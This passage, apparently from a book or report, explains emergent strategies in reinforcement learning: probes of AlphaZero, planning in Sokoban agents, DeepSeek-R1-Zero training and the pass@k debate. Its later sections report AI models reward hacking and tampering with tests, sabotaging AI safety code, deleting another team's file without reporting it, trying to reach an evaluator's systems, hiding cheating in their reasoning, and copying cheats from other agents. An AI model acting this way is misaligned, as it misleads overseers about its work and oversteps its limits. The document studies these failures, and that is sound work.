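For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turns the sum into a probability. Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b but does not change the chess network. The researchers trained most probes on 100,000 positions, mainly from human games, and tested them on 30,000 others. A penalty on the weights keeps the probe from using many activations. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute king safety from where the pieces stand, and it would then succeed even if the chess network had learned nothing about king safety.

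McGrath and colleagues trained separate probes for every layer and for many versions of the network saved during its million training steps. They also probed the raw board and an untrained network. If a probe does badly on both but well on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to read from the network.

For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved rapidly. In an earlier, longer version of the paper, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) reported that by step 64,000, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall score with less than a quarter of the squared error of always guessing the average. They also predicted AlphaZero's own evaluations from a handful of human concepts. Material (which pieces each side has left) began to matter at around step 16,000, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

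Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, looked at games between successive versions before seeing these results. He thought that the version from step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it understood material better, and that the next improvement, up to step 64,000, was mainly in king safety. His independent assessment roughly matches the order in which these factors emerged in the network's evaluations.

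The longer version also bears on whether a retrained AlphaGo would play move 37 again. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and compared its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move called the Berlin defence, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Human players had long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it. Someone who saw only one of the runs that favoured the Berlin might have concluded that self-play always leads to it. But the two replies are about equally good, and chance may matter less when one move is clearly better. In the two runs that the researchers probed, human concepts developed in much the same way.

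A successful probe does not show how the network uses the information. Kings with a row of pawns in front of them tend to be safe, so a probe for king safety might be detecting something about pawns. The network might also represent a concept that has no effect on its moves. McGrath and colleagues write that their method shows correlation, not causation, and explain that it is difficult to test causation by changing one concept at a time in a position. If a queen shields its king from attack, for example, moving the queen out of danger exposes the king to check, so the queen's safety and the king's safety both change. Researchers can alter the activations directly instead, but this may produce a combination that never occurs in play and make the rest of the network compute nonsense.

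A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, a grandmaster-strength transformer. Probes for concepts such as control of the centre were up to 85% accurate in its early layers but only 50–65% accurate in the deeper ones. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations", which may be right. McGrath and colleagues had given two more ordinary explanations for why some concepts faded in AlphaZero's later layers. The network may have used the information and discarded it, or it may have stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

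### Concepts without a name

Probes only find concepts that researchers thought to look for, which seriously limits their use for studying strategies that nobody foresaw. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to grandmasters.

In one example from Schut and colleagues, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead plays Qc1, moving the queen to White's back row so that the pieces can regroup on the other side of the board. This takes pressure off the king and gives Black time to respond, but Schut and colleagues say it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers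 that span the chess board", but warn that such labels oversimplify.

To find a concept, they started from AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and many rejected ones. In the Qc1 position, the preferred line begins with the queen's retreat. They looked for a list of weights, called a concept vector, that gives the preferred line a higher score than a rejected line at every step. With z⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along the rejected one, the problem is to

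minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The product v · z multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. Keeping the total size of the weights small tends to set most of them to zero, so the vector picks out something specific.

In an invented example with three activations, the preferred line leads to (4, 1, 2) and a rejected line leads to (2, 1, 3). The vector (1, 0, 0) fits because it scores the preferred line higher, 4 to 2. The vector (0, 0, −1) also fits, with scores of −2 and −3, so it is still unclear which vector reflects AlphaZero's reason. If another rejected line leads to (3, 1, 1), the second vector no longer fits, because it scores that line −1, higher than the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each preferred line with several rejected lines that branched off at different points. They also reversed the inequality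 to account for plans meant to prevent something.

The researchers tested each resulting vector by collecting positions that fitted it and using them to train another program that hadn't yet learned the concept. If this didn't help the program play similar positions, they discarded the vector. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that this step removed 97.6% of the vectors.

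To check for novelty, they next fed positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. A vector passed if the patterns in AlphaZero's games accounted for it better than the patterns in human games did. This removed a further 27.1%, which would leave 17 or 18 vectors out of every thousand. A human player may still have had an idea that passed the test, because the test compares only a sample of games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may understand a plan that rarely appears on the board.

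Four top grandmasters then took part in a study in which they solved positions based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new positions. Their scores measure how often they found AlphaZero's moves.

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but by small numbers of moves. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the players found five, three, two and one more of AlphaZero's moves than before.

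The study describes no control group, so the second set of positions may have been easier. The players may also have learned something cruder than the concepts. After seeing several solutions like Qc1, a strong player could guess that the natural attacking move was probably wrong and look for a quiet one. A better test would include positions where the natural move is correct, and would show some players AlphaZero's solutions for unrelated concepts. The study also counted AlphaZero's own choice as the right answer, much as TD-Gammon's rollouts were used to judge TD-Gammon's moves, although AlphaZero plays far better than any human.

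The players' comments are more encouraging than their scores, since Schut and colleagues report that the players understood and appreciated AlphaZero's plans. The 2025 paper says only that the results "suggest" an improvement, which seems about right. It also presents move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. But Schut and colleagues applied their method only to chess, so they don't explain what in AlphaGo's network led to that move.

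### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible. AlphaZero looks ahead by searching through future positions, but some agents learn Sokoban without any search procedure or built-in model of the game. One of these, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent from 2019, has a memory and runs its network several times before each move. It plays well, and it plays better with extra time to compute, which suggested that it might have learned to plan.

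Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network contained a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes paced in cycles at the start of a level, and showed that training encourages this. The network does a fixed amount of computing per step, so a few harmless steps give it more time to compute before it has to push a box.

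Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a DRC agent's internal workings in more detail. The agent's activations form a grid that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did, and another to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The probes predicted these directions far better from the agent's activations than from the raw board.

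The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent started with a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before acting, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour became more accurate over those steps.

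This is still a correlation. The arrows might reflect a decision made elsewhere in the network without affecting what the agent does. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched how the agent behaved.

The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. A probe's weights for each possible answer form a list of 32 numbers, so the researchers could add this list directly to a square's activations. They added the list for "never" to squares on the short route and the list for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of similar size.

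| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists sent the agent the long way about 30% of the time in most conditions, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can deter the agent from taking it. Their success also varied widely from one list to another. This comparison makes the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer less impressive. The results for the third layer are much harder to attribute to random disturbance, and the plans that the probes read after an intervention changed along with the behaviour.

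Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates their consequences and lets them guide its choice. Their interventions are strong evidence for the last part. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker because it comes mostly from examples in which the agent dropped a bad route. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents learn to plan in general.

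*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) criticizes earlier probing work for showing that a network contains a plan without explaining how the network computes it, and describes the planning algorithm inside a Sokoban network. On a 40 × 40 board, the original network failed because its plan faded and could not grow beyond 10 to 15 squares. The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to reduce this fault by adjusting the network's weights, after which the plan lasted longer and the agent got halfway through the level by step 100.

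### Exploring without a reward

Some agents learn to explore without being rewarded for it. In single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent one state to reach, such as a location in a maze, with no reward, demonstrations or intermediate goals. Agents trained this way have learned several skills for handling objects before they first reached the goal. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated why these agents explore in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*.

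The agent learns a vector for each state, and training gives states that follow one another similar vectors. The agent then chooses actions that it expects to lead to states with vectors similar to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this amounts to maximising a hidden reward:

hidden reward for state s = ψ(s) · ψ(goal)

where ψ(s) is the state's vector. At the start, nearly all states have similar vectors, so they all look like the goal. As the agent visits states without finding the goal, training makes them look less like it, and the agent moves on. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful route become more similar to the goal, so the agent follows that route again. This resembles the older trick of setting an agent's initial estimates far too high, but here nobody added it on purpose.

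Similarity to the goal falls because training has to separate the vectors of different states. Suppose the vectors for the goal and two ordinary states all start near (1, 0). Every vector must have length 1, so training can separate the two states by moving one to (0, 1) and the other to (0, −1). Both then have zero similarity to the goal, although the training was not designed to make them unattractive. Bastankhah and colleagues proved a version of this for high-dimensional vectors when the agent's experience does not include the goal.

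They then tested whether the effect needs a neural network. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs, they stored each state's vector in a plain table, and the agent still explored well. When they replaced the vectors with a separate similarity number for every pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience, probably because updating one state's vector changes its similarity to many other states at once.

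The explanation also predicts how changing the vectors should affect the agent's behavior. In a four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often and frequently detoured through the patch even on trips that reached the real goal. An observer who saw only these detours might have misunderstood the reason for them. When the researchers gave all the states in a room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided the room and found another way around.

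Designers might use the second change to keep an agent out of dangerous places, though the researchers call these experiments preliminary. Their theory covers agents that try to reach a particular state, and they tested it in mazes and one puzzle. They did not study agents that maximise a score more generally, so their results don't explain how an agent like the racing boat finds its lagoon.

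## Language models trained with automatically checked rewards

A language model can also be a reinforcement learning agent. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and the policy is the probability the model gives each possible next token. An episode is one complete answer. If a question has a known answer, a short program can supply the reward, for example 1 if the solution ends with the right number and 0 if it doesn't.

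AlphaZero began with random moves, but a language model has already trained on an enormous amount of human writing before it earns any reward. Researchers call the model at that stage the base model. If an unexpected strategy appears later, reinforcement learning may have discovered it, or the base model may already have used it occasionally.

### Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two parts of equal weight. For the accuracy reward, a program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. The model earns the format reward by putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. Neither part specifies how the model should reason. The team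 left out human-written solutions because it suspected they would limit what the model explored.

The model writes 16 answers to each question. The learning rule, called group relative policy optimisation, compares them with one another:

advantage = (this answer's reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The agent choosing between A and B also compared each reward with an average, but its average came from its earlier choices. Leaving out the format reward, the advantages are:

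| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare correct answer very strongly, but the model learns nothing from a question it never answers correctly, just as the agent that never tried B learned nothing about B.

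The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if the model makes a mistake, corrects it and finishes with the right number, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. If answers that include a check are right more often than those that don't, checking becomes more common, although the reward has no term for it.

Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, and the model produced more than 5 million answers in total. Its average accuracy on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek first reported 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. DeepSeek concedes that its filters could have missed reworded test questions in the training data. But the model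 also scored 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese olympiad that the company says took place after its base model's training data ended, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

### Longer answers and "wait"

The model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, though the reward didn't require long answers. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this growth as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation", which isn't quite right, because the team also set the maximum length. At step 8,200 it doubled that limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped as a result.

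The team also counted how often the model used ten words that suggest self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they appeared five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. In the best-known example, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" partway through an equation and began rechecking its steps.

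These counts are rather crude. The list includes "but" and "however", which people often use without checking anything, and longer answers contain more of almost every word. A rate per thousand words would be more informative. The rise in "wait" came at about the same time as the new length limit, so the limit may have contributed.

DeepSeek's researchers called the example an "aha moment" for them too, but they had hypothesized from the start that unrestricted training would produce new ways of reasoning. This is close to what Ronald and Sipper called "unsurprising surprise", since the team expected new ways of reasoning without knowing what form they would take.

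The same reward also led DeepSeek-R1-Zero to sometimes mix English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, which made it hard to read. A correct answer earned the same reward whether the model used one language or both. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the added reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance.

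### New abilities or more frequent ones?

Reinforcement learning clearly made DeepSeek-R1-Zero better at answering correctly on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether such training also lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving both models many attempts. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

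1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Training can raise a model's average success rate on the first attempt while reducing the range of problems it can solve over many attempts. In a hypothetical example with two problems, the base model solves the first half the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Model | Average success on the first attempt | Average success within 256 attempts |
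|---|---|---|
| Base | 26% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in maths, programming and visual problems. Trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts. On AIME problems, the base model could also solve nearly everything that the trained model could.

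A model might guess a number correctly with enough attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it got right, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The results were similar for code, where guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

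The researchers also found that the base model was quite likely to write the trained model's answers. This evidence is weaker because it covers 16 answers to each of only two problems. The maths models they tested had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion, so the results don't show what happened in that model.

Self-checking also seems to exist in models before reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues sampled 2,048 answers per question from a base model on the hardest AIME problems, and the correct answers tended to be long and include reflection. They cite three other studies that trace such behaviour to base models. This is consistent with DeepSeek's report that its base model's training text contained a lot of maths and code, along with many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could have picked up the habit from this text, and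 reinforcement learning could then have made it common.

According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), some models, including Qwen2.5-Math, can improve when trained with random or incorrect rewards, as they do with correct ones. A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on abilities the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math is one of the models researchers use most in this dispute, and its results may not hold for other models.

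### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), an early reply, tested too few attempts to settle whether training had strengthened the models' reasoning. It found that three of four trained models kept a clear lead over their base models as attempts increased, and presented this as a sign of stronger reasoning. But it stopped at 16 attempts, and the base models in the other study often needed tens or hundreds to catch up.

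In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 usually falls but argue that this doesn't show that the model has gained no new abilities. During training, the model typically answers each problem about eight times. If one of the eight answers is right, its estimated chance of success is 1/8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems.

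Their measurements support this. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, first-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed all eight times, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Under DeepSeek's rule, the model would learn nothing from eight failures, but these researchers scored each wrong answer −1, so training could still make those wrong answers less likely.

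Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some became solvable early in training. This suggests, but does not prove, that training added new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row, so the base model may already have been able to solve some of these problems. Giving it more attempts would show how many.

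Outside help also raises pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then applies reinforcement learning. The trained models beat their base models at both 1 and 256 attempts. The new ideas may have come from the teacher, so this result probably doesn't conflict with the work of Yue and colleagues, who had found that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's solutions.

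*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that reinforcement learning improves skills the model already has, and that this puts long solutions within reach because the chances of getting each step right multiply. For example, if a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it completes the whole solution about once in 27,000 attempts. Even with 256 attempts, it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at all. If training raises the figure for each step to 90%, without teaching the model any new kind of step, it succeeds on 12% of first attempts.

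Researchers have also examined models' internal features to see whether training creates new reasoning behaviour or strengthens what was already there, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features whose measured link with reasoning was close to zero early in training and clearly positive at the end. The paper presents these features as evidence that training built new reasoning behaviour, but they might also be faint existing features that grew strong enough to measure.

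Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, trained probes to detect planted reasoning mistakes from the activations of a small model, OLMo-2-1B. The probes worked about equally well at all 13 stages of training, which suggests that the model's internal representation of a mistake didn't become clearer. The model's first-attempt accuracy on school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its success rate within 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so in this case training didn't narrow the range of problems it could solve. With a gain of only three points on the first attempt, there may have been little internal change to find.

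The evidence fairly consistently shows that ordinary training of this kind works mostly by making existing solutions more frequent, at least in the small open models that researchers have the resources to test this way. It doesn't show that this is all reinforcement learning can do. The disagreement also depends on what counts as new. The network that imitated human Go players gave AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37, a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so it would have had a 63% chance of playing the move at least once in 10,000 attempts. By the standard of pass@10,000, a program that copied people could probably have found the move, but it had no way to identify the move as a good one.

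### When training causes the cheating

A language model can earn its reward without doing what the designer wanted, as the boat that circled for points did. To show that reward training caused such behaviour, researchers need to watch it develop during training or compare models that were trained differently.

For tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer, DeepSeek trained a reward model to predict which of two responses was more helpful. As training on that reward continued, the reward rose while the language model's performance on programming contest problems fell. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as reward hacking. To limit it, the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. The team had avoided learned reward models altogether for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, also because of reward hacking.

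Checking answers with a program doesn't remove the problem if the check is flawed. In the earlier experiment, a model's solutions increasingly passed such a check but failed a stricter one.

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also misbehave on others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to that reward. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it attempted sabotage 12% of the time. In another version of the experiment, the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, and the model still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

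The amount of cheating was similar, so the second result is hard to explain if cheating simply makes a model worse in general. The model seems to have learned something different from the same actions depending on whether the instructions allowed them. Because the researchers added the documents about cheating, the experiment shows what can happen once a model cheats but does not measure how often ordinary training leads to cheating.

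*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tests whether a model that learns harmless cheats will also cheat when the stakes are high, and finds that it does. It uses a set of 8,993 varied tasks built for this purpose. The model learned from examples of cheating instead of earning rewards for it, which makes the cause easy to identify. However, the result may not fully apply to a model that discovers its own cheats by trial and error.

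### How often finished models cheat

Most published rates of cheating come from finished models, which have been through several kinds of training, usually including reinforcement learning. Their developers rarely publish the details of that training. A high rate shows that the model cheats on that test but not which part of its training is responsible.

The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rate Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* is 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

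In one run, an agent was asked to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This freed the space, so the agent had met the literal request, much as the robot arm had when it raised the bottom of the Lego block. Gray Swan's test counts tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries that the agent should have respected, as well as the classic loophole in a score.

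Each variant of a scenario ran five times. Even with several hundred runs per model, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% would be only a run or two, too little to rank the two OpenAI models. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios are fair.

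The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range of cheating rates in July 2026. In its tests, a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal through an action that is against the rules or outside the task, which doesn't necessarily imply an intent to deceive. According to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, five models made 475 attempts each, and the share of attempts with cheating ranged from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

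These figures are lower bounds, because another language model reviewed the attempts and may have missed some cases. AISI found no clear trend with capability and concludes that the details of training matter a great deal. That is a reasonable guess, but five models from two companies are too few to establish it.

The most dramatic case came from a task that AISI had set up wrongly, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert, but the attempt failed and did no damage. Impossible tasks are useful for testing how far models will go, but they are a poor guide to how often models cheat in ordinary work, because they leave no honest way to succeed.

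In 2025 the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against Stockfish, an engine they had no realistic chance of beating. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly, while the earlier o1-preview attempted to tamper in 36%. A reader could argue that the models followed the instruction, since it was only to win, but chess players would say that the rules were part of the task.

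Explicit instructions against cheating reduce it but do not eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure, lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the rules. Four models cheated more under an instruction against it, but this may be chance, because one extra case among a model's 23 tasks changes its rate by more than four percentage points.

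Cheating rates differ so much between tests that no single figure describes a model. The research organisation METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested. In AISI's test, the same model cheated less often than the older GPT-5.4, at 12.6%. Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another METR test.

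Cheating also makes it harder to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of human work, that the model can complete about half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for this model ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. The boat's score was also a poor measure of racing, but anyone could see that by watching the video.

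Asking the model isn't a reliable alternative. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge their cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. In some cases, models considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

### Agents that copy a cheat

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard, simulated teams of programming agents that were instructed not to cheat and could see one another's submitted work. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* summarises the results of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models.

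| Situation | Agents exposed to cheating that cheated | Other agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing a teammate's accepted solution | 94% | 4% |
| On a new problem | 70% | 32% |
| In a network of 256 agents, depending on their neighbours | 44% | 2% |

Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording the plan before collecting data. Because the experiments varied what the agents saw, they are strong evidence that seeing an accepted cheat causes agents to cheat more.

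Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat rejected, 34% later cheated, far below 94% but well above the 4% of agents that had seen only honest work, possibly because even a rejected solution shows the agent an approach it wouldn't otherwise have tried. The 32% rate among unexposed agents on new problems is harder to interpret. Those problems may have made cheating easier, or seeing a teammate's honest work may have discouraged it in the first comparison.

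The exposure changed the text the agents read, not their networks, so the spread isn't reinforcement learning. Reward training may still have made the agents more likely to copy whatever passes a check, but so might ordinary training on human text, in which people often copy what worked for others. Repeating the experiment with versions of one model saved before, during and after reward training would help separate these explanations.

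## How news reports, videos and demonstrations present the behaviour

News reports about unexpected strategies are usually based on a real result, and many explain it reasonably well after a few paragraphs. Headlines and short clips explain it less well because they have little room to cover what the agent was rewarded for or how often it failed.

### Hide-and-seek headlines

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned to ride boxes because the simulator let an agent push itself forward without touching the ground. The simulator calculates every movement from the laws that OpenAI's developers programmed, so an agent cannot break them, although Hinchliffe wrote in *AI breaks simulated laws of physics to win at hide and seek* that the agents were doing so. Box surfing does break the real laws of physics, so the headline would have been more accurate without the word "simulated".

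Other accounts used similar language. *Ready or Not*, a newsletter item, described the agents as "hacking the game world's physics", and Two Minute Papers, a video series about research papers, titled its video on the result *OpenAI Plays Hide and Seek…and Breaks The Game!*. OpenAI had encouraged such language a little by writing in *Emergent tool use* that agents often "exploit the environment you build or the physics engine in an unintended way". Hinchliffe quoted the remark in an article that also imagined an equally unpredictable AI in a war.

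Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* describes a different trick, in which hiders got rid of ramps by shoving them through the walls at a certain angle. "Glitch", which Engadget also used, fits this trick better than it fits box surfing, since walls are supposed to be solid. "Cheat" is harder to justify, because OpenAI took points from agents that went too far outside the play area but not from agents that pushed a ramp out of it.

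Some reports also got the amount of practice wrong. Engadget put the seekers' use of ramps at 75 million games and the hiders' response at about 85 million. Baker and colleagues had given those figures as intervals between stages, so the correct totals are about 100 million and 110 million. A line under the headline of Benson's *Scientists have created A.I. bots* reads that it "only took 4,000 games". According to the article, the agents played nearly 500 million games, with about 4,000 running at a time. The figure in the line is too low by a factor of more than 100,000, which makes the agents look like very quick learners.

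KDnuggets headlined a 2019 article "OpenAI Tried to Train AI Agents to Play Hide-And-Seek but Instead They Were Shocked by What They Learned". The agents did learn to play hide-and-seek, though the word "instead" suggests that the training went wrong. Only the last two stages surprised the researchers.

Quanta Magazine published the fullest of these accounts and included sceptics, but it described box surfing as an innovative use of tools without mentioning that a real person couldn't do it. It also told readers that the simulator prevented real-world impossibilities such as walking through walls. Someone who read only this account might think the agents had found a technique that would work outside the simulator. Hinchliffe's account, read alone, might instead suggest that they had escaped the simulator's rules.

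### Had anyone seen the Q*bert bug before?

The headline of Leswing's *A computer was trained to play Qbert and immediately broke the game* adds that no human had ever broken it in this way. The word "immediately" is wrong, because Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained each agent on 400 processors for ten hours. Only one of the three training runs in their main comparison ended with an average score above 17,000, and the network that exploited the bug still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games.

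Similar reports included the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q*bert Atari video game*, Inverse's *A.I. Uses Evolutionary Algorithm to Find Previously Unknown Video Game Hack*, Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* and MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games*. The blog The Cyber Hacker copied its story, *A video game-playing AI beat Q*bert* (2018), from The Verge.

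| Report | Had a person found the bug before? | Describes the evolutionary method | Mentions the failed games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leswing | "No human ever has" | Yes | Yes |
| BBC | No human "is believed" to have | Yes | No |
| Inverse | "Never-before-seen" | Yes | Yes |
| Silicon UK | "Previously unknown" | Yes | Yes |
| MIT Technology Review | Doesn't say | Yes | No |
| The Cyber Hacker | Apparently not | Yes | No |

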